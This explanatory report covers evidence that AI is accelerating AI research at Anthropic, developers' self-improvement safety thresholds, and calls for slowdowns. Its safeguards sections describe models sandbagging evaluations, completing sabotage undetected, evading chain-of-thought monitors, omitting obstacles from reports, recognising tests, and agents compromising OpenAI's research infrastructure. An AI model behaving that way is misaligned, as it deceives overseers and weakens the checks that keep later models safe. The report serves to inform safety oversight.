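METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic used more compute each year, but steady growth would only have continued the old trend. The trend steepens only if some input grows faster than before or a given amount of it achieves more.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026, though it calls this figure substantially uncertain. On that estimate, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times the old pace without AI's contribution, instead of twice the old pace. METR also thinks that other causes probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025, and that AI's share has grown since.

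The AI behind this gain mostly helps people instead of replacing them. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, although researchers had seen "signs of life". OpenAI's records likewise show that agents rarely plan research and that people still supply most of the core ideas. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that one Anthropic researcher credited AI with promising directions that came up only because people could give Claude ten ideas and see which ones worked. A person with many ideas but poor agents would have had to choose one or two. Being able to test many ideas thus makes up for some of the judgement that models lack, at least where each test is small.

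The timing loosely supports the link to AI. The acceleration seems to start in October 2025, roughly when Claude became able to write code alone for hours. But much else changed at Anthropic around then. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, points out that 2 of the 11 researchers METR quoted gave hiring as a cause. One ranked it first, and the other put it in the top two. A third favoured an explanation that Anthropic removed from the report, leaving only "redacted non-AI factor".

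METR also lists reasons it may have underestimated the acceleration. Some growth rates appeared to have risen further in recent months, and gains in the AECI have sometimes understated the change in what models can do in practice. Rodriguez gives the example of mathematics, where test scores have not risen much faster but models have begun to solve famous open problems.

### One jump or a steeper line

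The philosopher Toby Ord reads the index differently. Claude Mythos came from a much bigger training run than earlier models, and such runs tend to produce a one-off jump. According to Rodriguez, Ord finds that after allowing for a jump, the remaining trend is only about 1.4 times as steep as the old one.

At the old pace, the AECI would have gained about 15 points in a year, but the new trend is about 29 points a year. If the underlying pace did not change, a one-time jump would have to account for the other 14 points. If the pace rose to 1.4 times the old one, it would account for about 21 points and the jump for only about 8. The difference matters for forecasting because only a faster pace would add the same extra points again every year.

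dprkay, a pseudonymous commenter on the forum LessWrong, had Claude Opus 5.5 replot METR's chart in several ways. A jump with Mythos followed by a line 1.63 times as steep as the old one fitted the data quite well. Starting the new slope ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, to give researchers time to benefit from it, raised that to 1.69.

The progress of the smaller Opus models is harder to explain by a jump from a bigger training run. Leaving out Mythos, dprkay found that their scores recently rose by almost 35 points a year, faster than those of the Mythos line. If only Mythos had benefited from a bigger run, the Opus models should have stayed near the old trend. Anthropic may have trained them on Mythos' output, which would let them catch up for a while. Such distillation would mean that a model had helped to build its successors, but it would not show that research as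 a whole had become faster.

| Reading of the data | Growth since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, across other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR, with models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Ord, after allowing for a jump with Mythos | about 1.4 times |
| dprkay, jump plus a new slope | 1.6 to 1.7 times |

Every version therefore still shows some acceleration, though 1.1 times would be too small to matter much. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies to Ord that the index was never METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part of the evidence that Anthropic let METR publish. METR does say that the unpublished evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. Outsiders have to decide how much to trust METR on this, and its long record of publishing results that complicate its own measurements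 counts in its favour.

### Unreleased models and other developers

The chart also depends on models that the public cannot test. The Indian Express gives their codenames as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and says that Anthropic finished training them between July and October 2026. Zvi writes that someone using only public models could still describe the year as a step up with Mythos and no change of pace. The internal models make that description much harder to defend, and help raise the estimate from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document to 1.9.

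These extra points are not fully independent of the rest. dprkay notes that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 each have the same date as a public model, and infers that each pair may be two versions of one model from a single pretraining run. Counting both would then add little information about the trend. Companies have also always had unreleased models, so if Anthropic measured its older internal models less thoroughly, a chart with the newest ones added could rise too steeply at the end.

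When METR included other developers' models, its estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR says this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, so that some of the later rise was catching up, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models are. Rodriguez reports that the economist Karthik Tadepalli tried to check METR's result with public data, expecting to undermine it, but was convinced by it. According to Naam, two other economists, Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. Their finding need not contradict METR's, which ruled out only faster growth in training compute. Anthropic could have accelerated its hiring or its spending on data while training compute stayed on trend.

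### The late arrival of reasoning models

nostalgebraist, another pseudonymous writer, has an explanation that needs no help from AI at all. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that opened in 2024, the writer points out that progress on the ECI had already doubled in speed once, in mid-to-late 2024. The cause then was the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Most of that acceleration came from OpenAI. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their trend also became about twice as steep.

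Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has sped up twice. On this account, Anthropic benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI did. Nobody credited the 2024 acceleration to coding agents, which were then too weak to have caused it.

Epoch AI's work supports the first half of this argument. In April 2026 it fitted several curves to four measures of capability. For the ECI, METR's time horizon and the mathematics index, the best fit was a separate straight line for reasoning models, which started higher and rose two to three times as fast as the line for other models. The fourth measure, a programming test called WeirdML in which a model gets five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. It had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change would have been hard to detect. But Epoch AI also noted that the three measures that showed acceleration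 mostly cover programming and mathematics, the fields best suited to reinforcement learning.

METR's published reply is only partly convincing. METR accepts that other causes mattered in late 2025 and argues that they do not explain why progress is still so fast a year later. But OpenAI's acceleration in 2024 also lasted, and its trend stayed roughly straight at the steeper rate. The same change could have come later at Anthropic and could last just as long. METR saw unpublished figures on algorithmic progress that might help distinguish between the two explanations.

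If reasoning training caused the change, Anthropic's trend should stay at about its present slope in future models, or flatten as the method matures. If AI assistance caused it, the slope should steepen again as the assistants improve, unless something else holds research back.

### Real tasks at OpenAI and Google

Naam doubts that benchmark progress reveals much about research inside a company. Using records of real tasks published by OpenAI and Google, he calculates that agents at Google complete 80% of tasks that would take a person about nine minutes. The figure for OpenAI is about 16 minutes, after adjusting for unclear requests and faulty tools. Converting ECI scores to METR's time horizon gives estimates 41 times as long as his figure for Google and 33 times as long as his figure for OpenAI.

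METR had expected a gap, because an expert on a project might need only a tenth of the time taken by the newcomers METR uses to measure task length. A tenfold difference would explain much of the 33-fold gap, but not all.

The 80% standard is also sensitive to failures unrelated to length. Suppose 15% of requests fail whatever their length, because the researcher left out something essential or a tool was broken. To succeed 80% of the time overall, the agent must succeed on 94% of the remaining requests. On METR's curve, with the steepness assumed in the earlier invented example, this alone cuts the 80% horizon to a quarter of its length. Naam's adjustment for OpenAI is meant to remove such failures, but its size is a matter of judgement.

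The gap is smaller at a 50% success rate. OpenAI's agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help in October 2026, which suggests a 50% horizon between two and three hours. METR's figure for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, counting cheating as failure, was 11.3 hours. Project experience could account for this four- or fivefold difference.

Naam's evidence about growth challenges METR's conclusion more than his evidence about levels does. Between June and October, OpenAI's 80% horizon on real tasks grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend predicts. If models improve twice as fast on tests but hardly at all on the jobs researchers give them, a doubling of the index could mean little for the next model. However, a change in the tasks researchers delegate could hide some improvement. The figures also come from OpenAI and Google, while METR studied Anthropic, which has not released comparable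 data. Naam calls its silence irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace.

The two kinds of measurement can also both be correct. METR found that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, while Naam's horizons measure how much an agent finishes on its own. An agent that fails at one in five sixteen-minute tasks still saves a lot of time if the person using it can spot the failure quickly and try again.

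### Whether the gains can feed themselves

A doubling of the pace does not by itself mean it will keep rising. The AECI since October 2025 fits a single straight line, steeper than the old one, whereas self-reinforcing progress would make the line bend upwards.

Whether it does so depends on how fast ideas become harder to find. Let *r* be the number of times that AI software doubles in efficiency whenever the total amount of research done so far doubles. Suppose also that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of processors, so that software twice as efficient gives twice as much research per month. Each doubling of efficiency then takes

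2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the one before. If *r* is 2 and the first doubling takes 12 months, the next two take about 8.5 and 6. If *r* is 1, every doubling takes 12 months. If *r* is 0.5, they take 12, 24 and 48 months, and progress slows down although the researchers keep getting better.

The need for experiments makes acceleration harder. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, as in Cotra's formula, and experiment compute stays fixed, then doubling the efficiency of the AI researchers multiplies the speed of research by only √2. Progress then accelerates only if *r* is greater than 2. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* finds that this obstacle and the months needed to train each new generation would both slow progress but need not stop it from accelerating. Better algorithms have historically also reduced the compute that experiments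 and training runs need, so the same processors can run more of them, and a developer could gradually shorten its training runs.

That workaround succeeds only if small experiments predict the results of large ones. A more efficient algorithm lets a laboratory run twice as many tests, but several gains, including those from Primer's wider layers and from automated searches, shrank or disappeared at larger scale. The final tests of a frontier model also remain very expensive.

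METR saw no sign that algorithmic progress, training compute, experiment compute or data would seriously hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months, and concluded that there was a significant risk of even faster acceleration. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information, and Anthropic removed the details. METR is not confident in this part of its assessment, and the most dramatic forecasts depend on this part.

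A public measure of training efficiency would help. According to Zvi's *AI #196*, OpenAI has published how the perplexity of its pretraining improved over time, asked other developers to do the same, and proposed using the figure to track the pace of progress. Perplexity doesn't saturate as a benchmark does, but more computing power lowers it as well as better methods, so outsiders would also need to know how much computing power was used to separate the two effects. It also reveals little about post-training, where much of the recent progress may have come from. METR had Anthropic's historical data on efficiency in pretraining and reinforcement learning, but its estimates of algorithmic progress are redacted.

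### Forecasts

Expert forecasts differed widely before METR's report came out. In *Import AI 455*, published in May, Clark (2026) gave at least a 60% probability that AI research and development without any human involvement would happen by the end of 2028. He said he had reached this conclusion reluctantly, from public information. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* put the chance of full automation by the same date at slightly below 30%, which was almost double its author's previous estimate.

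METR's report led several of the more cautious forecasters to expect faster progress. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. According to Rodriguez, Greenblatt now says he was seriously wrong and treats the report as a big step towards superintelligence within one to two years. Shlegeris puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three.

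In *AI 2027*, the scenario published in 2025 by the group now called the AI Futures Project, a speed-up of this size arrives in early 2027. If METR is right, Anthropic would be a few months ahead of that scenario. Benjamin Todd, founder of the research organisation 80,000 Hours, extrapolated from Anthropic's automation figures and projected that AI would lead most of the research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. His projection assumes that the last tasks to automate are no harder than the first. AI's record on whole research projects gives little reason to expect this.

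Cotra's "naive extrapolation" is even faster and gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Naam starts from the real-task data and sees capabilities far below what the forecasts assume, with the gap widening each month. These forecasters disagree more about the returns to further research than about today's speed-up, and there is little public evidence on those returns. A year of index scores rising at one steeper rate is consistent with a value of *r* above or below the threshold.

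## Safety thresholds and pauses tied to automated AI research

If AI doubles the pace at which a laboratory improves its models, the laboratory has half as long to examine each model before the next one. Developers want this speed, but their safety policies also list it as a danger, along with AI help for biological weapons and cyberattacks. The policies set thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer promises stronger safeguards. In November 2026, OpenAI released its first public model above a threshold for AI self-improvement, and a METR researcher argued that Anthropic had crossed its own threshold.

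### Why faster research is a hazard

Rodriguez points out that each round of self-improvement leaves less time to check a new model before it starts helping to build its successor. Suppose a developer finishes a model every six months and needs two months to test it properly. If development becomes twice as fast, testing takes up two of the three months between models, and if it becomes four times as fast, the next model is finished before testing ends. AI could speed up the testing too, but the developer would then rely on other models' work to judge the new one.

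A model could also do harm through the research itself. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes two such dangers from OpenAI's system card, the company's report on the two models' abilities and risks. First, a model could corrupt research that later decisions depend on. It could alter the code or results of an evaluation, produce unsuitable training data, put security holes into research software or mislead researchers about an experiment. Such work might look ordinary and do no immediate damage, but if it got past automatic checks and human reviewers, it could weaken the safety measures of later models. Second, research agents might obtain passwords or a copy of a model's weights and run without permission.

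Corrupted research would be hard to spot because models already do so much of the routine work. For instance, nobody can read the billions of grades a data filter produces, and those grades help determine what the next model learns. It is also hard to tell whether a model misled people on purpose, as Owen and Bye found with the misleading reports in InnovationEval.

### How the policies define the threshold

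The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model is "High" if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with what those researchers had in 2024. A model is "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research. It meets that definition if it is an agent that outperforms human research scientists, or if, for several months, it enables improvements as large as the one from OpenAI's o1 to its o3 in a fifth of the time they took in 2024. At that level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate.

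Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets a threshold at the point where AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, Rodriguez reports, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its own AI development. The October 2024 version of the policy estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, so two years of progress in one would mean growth of 35², or roughly 1,000-fold, within a year. That version also had a lower threshold for models that could fully automate the job of an entry-level researcher working remotely.

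Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework sets separate levels for accelerating AI research and automating it. A model reaches the acceleration level when its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. It reaches the automation level when it can do all the work of "any team of researchers at Google focused on improving AI" at a comparable cost.

| Developer and level | What has to be true | What it measures |
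|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Every researcher gains the equivalent of a good mid-career engineer | Help to individual researchers |
| OpenAI, Critical | An agent outperforms human scientists, or progress is five times as fast as in 2024 | Autonomy or speed |
| Anthropic | AI brings two years of progress in one | Speed |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI makes progress substantially faster than before | Speed |
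| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can replace any team that works on improving AI | Autonomy |

A laboratory could be above one of these thresholds and well below another. A model that served as an excellent assistant to every researcher would meet OpenAI's definition of High, even if a shortage of processors kept the next model from arriving any sooner. METR's estimate for Anthropic, about twice the earlier pace, matches the number in Anthropic's policy but is far below the fivefold speed in OpenAI's definition of Critical. Google DeepMind's acceleration level has no number, which leaves the company a lot of room to decide when it has been reached. Its October safety report on Gemini 4 Argon attributed the model's strong results to more investment and computing power, an explanation that would keep the model below that level.

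Another weakness of speed-based thresholds is that a developer can confirm it has crossed one only after progress has sped up. Stronger security and monitoring take months to build, so a developer that starts when it measures a doubling in the pace of progress will be late. OpenAI's High level can give an earlier warning because it is based on the help a model gives researchers, which comes before any effect on the pace of new models.

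### GPT-6.2 Astra and the "High" rating

In November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it rated High for self-improvement, and GPT-6.2 Sol, which did not reach that level. OpenAI called Astra the first such model that it was "deploying externally", which leaves open whether an unreleased model had reached High earlier. According to Zvi, the system card lists five tests. In Internal Research Debugging, the model gets code and logs from failed experiments at OpenAI and must find the cause. In KernelGen 1P, it must write a kernel that runs faster on an OpenAI chip than a reference version and gives the same output. The other three, NanoGPT, PostTrainBench Lite and MLE-Bench Revised, closely resemble the public NanoGPT speedrun, PostTrainBench and MLE-bench.

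Zvi calls the rise on NanoGPT a huge jump, though he would like OpenAI to look harder at places where scores fell. He doesn't think the five tests give a full picture, but he finds them good enough when combined with OpenAI's experience of using the model. The rating has to rely heavily on that experience, because High is defined by how much the model helps researchers, and scores on well-defined tasks such as writing a kernel don't convert directly into that. Astra and Sol were very close on OpenAI's own capabilities index, although only one of them received the rating. Other tests showed larger differences between the two, so the rating is defensible, but OpenAI must have used some judgement in deciding where to set the threshold.

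In one survey, 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer with a 2024 model. This comparison is closer to the framework's definition of High than any of the five tests. The definition also mentions a mid-career engineer and the year 2024, so the survey question seems to have been written with it in mind. But the survey is not one of the five tests, so it is safer to treat it as supporting evidence than as the test that decided the rating.

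The researchers' preference for the model is fairly strong supporting evidence. If the 28 were a fair sample, probably more than 80% of all OpenAI researchers prefer the model. But preference doesn't measure output. Researchers might choose the model because it is available at any hour, can run in several copies and never needs managing, even if the engineer would have solved harder problems. "Newest internal model" may also refer to a stronger model than the one OpenAI released.

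### The safeguards and their weak point

OpenAI says that it has applied its strongest safeguards yet to the new models. It expanded its monitoring for misaligned behaviour, tightened the containment of agents during training and evaluation, and limited who can use the more permissive versions of GPT-6.2 Astra. It is hard to say how much of this the self-improvement rating caused, because Astra and Sol also both met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI says the strengthened safeguards cover both models, including the one that did not reach High for self-improvement.

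Many of the protections date from the previous model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the Preparedness Framework required safeguards even for use inside the company because of that model's cyber abilities and capacity to act alone. OpenAI encrypted the saved copies of the model and restricted access to them. A monitor checked every use of the model with tools and could page a person to stop a job. New versions had to pass an alignment evaluation before any staff could use them, then went through a period of restricted use before more researchers could have them as coding agents.

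Much of this monitoring depends on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts. GPT-6 Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling that text and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI's testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on an evaluation without being caught, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks undetected. In some tests GPT-6.2 Astra was even better at evading the monitors, and it was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of its reports. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, so its good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

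These were mostly tests in which people had asked the model to hide something. In ordinary alignment evaluations, GPT-6 Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, it also received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. But monitors matter most when training has failed to make a model trustworthy, and these findings are least reassuring in that case. Zvi accepts that monitors that see both the reasoning and the actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage. But he expects that reading the reasoning will soon be of little use where it matters most, and he sees no plan at OpenAI to fix this.

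The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* summarises why Jakub Pachocki is worried about monitoring models' written reasoning. Monitoring works best if developers never reward or punish what a model writes in its reasoning, because the model then has no direct incentive to hide anything. Pachocki thinks this approach is breaking down because reasoning now mixes with messages that OpenAI has to supervise, models are learning to manipulate their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing it down. He expects the pace of AI progress to depend increasingly on confidence in monitoring rather than on capability.

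### Whether Anthropic has crossed its line

In its risk report of February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Claude model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. In May, METR published a review of that argument and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had given METR some unpublished material for the review.

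The main evidence was a survey of how staff used the model. METR found that the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also objected that the argument ignored the danger of AI greatly speeding up research without fully automating it. METR recommended larger surveys with better wording and more finely graded answers, and other evidence that would give earlier warning.

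METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, based on evidence from outside Anthropic's report. This included its own tests of the model and the absence of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated an important field since its release. With only the evidence in Anthropic's report, METR would probably have disagreed. When a company's risk report reaches a correct conclusion, it can be harder to notice that its method will fail on a stronger model. Anthropic planned to revise its report, and METR published a second review to cover the expected changes.

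In its next risk report, in August, Anthropic said that it did not believe its models had reached the two-years-in-one threshold, and it invited METR to examine the claim. METR read both the public report and a private version, and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, which did not rule out that the pace had already doubled.

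On 5 November, METR published its own estimate of a doubling. METR's Ajeya Cotra compared this estimate with Anthropic's policy and concluded that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold "has already been crossed".

Her reading is reasonable, but the answer depends on how much of the doubling has to come from AI. On METR's estimate, Anthropic would be at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI, so AI multiplies the pace by 2/1.2, or about 1.7. If the threshold counts only what AI adds, the central estimate falls a little short. If it counts the total pace, with AI as the main cause, Anthropic is at the threshold. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times is much wider than the gap between these two readings, so no measurement available today could settle whether Anthropic has reached the threshold.

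Whether progress has doubled also depends on the baseline. METR compared the past year with March 2024 to October 2025, while Anthropic's 2024 policy referred to average progress since 2018.

A company that could be at 1.7 or at 2, and expects to go faster, needs the promised safety protections now, whichever figure is correct. Anthropic's warning to investors that it might soon meet the definition supports the same conclusion.

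In his reply to METR, carried by ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish did not say whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. He promised a report "in the coming weeks" with Anthropic's analysis, including where the company stands under its Responsible Scaling Policy and new steps on safety and security. Until a company publishes its reasons for concluding that it has or hasn't crossed its threshold, outsiders can't tell whether the threshold has had any effect.

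### What OpenAI's restrictions did to its research

OpenAI interrupted some of its research in the summer of 2026 because of a security breach and a cyber threshold, not its self-improvement threshold. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure (the Hugging Face incident), it shut down the service that runs the isolated environments used in training, then restored it with heavy restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, while other research continued.

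OpenAI imposed a second round of restrictions on 7 August, when it concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased. OpenAI later explained that a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. The restrictions required Astra to run in more secure research environments, and OpenAI paused any work that did not comply.

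OpenAI published what happened to its processors in the following week. The allocation to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2% and made up about 85% of the drop. These figures are enough to work out how large each share was. If *A* is the computing that Astra-class models had before the change and *B* what the others had, then

0.172*B* = 0.85 × 0.592*A*, so *B* ≈ 2.9*A*.

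Astra-class work had therefore been using about a quarter of the reinforcement learning computing that OpenAI analysed, and its share fell to about a tenth. The total fell by only about 2%. The analysis did not cover everything OpenAI ran. The starting week was also unusual, because the July restrictions had already cut Astra-class work sharply and most of the remaining runs were tests of new safety and security measures.

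OpenAI sees the episode as evidence that computing power stays valuable under new controls and will shift to other uses. The Next Web is more critical, pointing out that this shift happened even though the company that imposed the restriction wanted it to work. Both descriptions fit the data, but the restriction was meant to contain one dangerous model, and moving processors to weaker models is consistent with that goal. The restriction would have done much less to slow AI research, because researchers can test a new loss function or data filter on a weaker model and apply it to the strong one when the restrictions end.

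The allocation of processors also does not show how much progress was lost. An hour of processor time spent on experiments with an older model may reveal less about the next model than an hour spent on Astra would have. OpenAI mentions reports from staff who found other uses for the processors, but it has not measured how useful they were.

OpenAI reported in November that it had documented 77% more workweeks on safety and alignment in September than in January. It attributed the increase to new hires and researchers who changed fields, and said that growth sped up after the July incident. The Next Web reports that safety monitoring already adds 20% to OpenAI's computing needs. This extra work and computing slow a developer slightly but continuously, and may matter more in the long run than a two-week pause.

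### Calls to slow down, and their opponents

In July, Pachocki signed an open letter asking the US government to pace the development of AI. In his September essay he wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has shared safety standards. He wants commitments such as OpenAI's framework and Anthropic's policy to become widely required and enforced by outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies. He and OpenAI also want regulators to make developers publish their progress towards recursive self-improvement.

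Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the best-known appeal on 12 September, urging developers to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" so that safety measures could catch up. Anthropic also committed to hosting outside evaluators, separately from METR's investigation. The appeal concerns the pace of capabilities in general, not the use of AI in research. But if METR is right that AI causes most of Anthropic's acceleration, limiting what agents may do in research would be one of the most direct ways to slow down.

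The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call. Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang and President Donald Trump disagreed with it. Nvidia sells the processors on which most developers train their models, so a slowdown could greatly reduce its sales, though Huang could still be right. Trump's administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety.

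Competition makes a voluntary slowdown difficult, whatever its opponents' motives. METR's investigation ran from August to October, so Anthropic was developing its models at about twice the old pace while Amodei was asking the industry to slow down. Neither he nor any other developer can easily slow down alone, because the others may then get ahead. A common limit would avoid this, but only if developers could check one another's compliance, and measuring each developer's total computing use would not be enough. In the week after 7 August, OpenAI's total hardly changed although its work on Astra more than halved, because the processors taken from Astra went to other models.

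Any agreement would therefore also have to settle what the restricted processors may be used for instead. OpenAI suggests that the debate about pace should cover how best to use this computing power. One possibility is to reserve it for work on alignment and monitoring, which Pachocki considers too far behind. Outsiders would then need to tell that work apart from ordinary model development, even though the two often use the same training runs.
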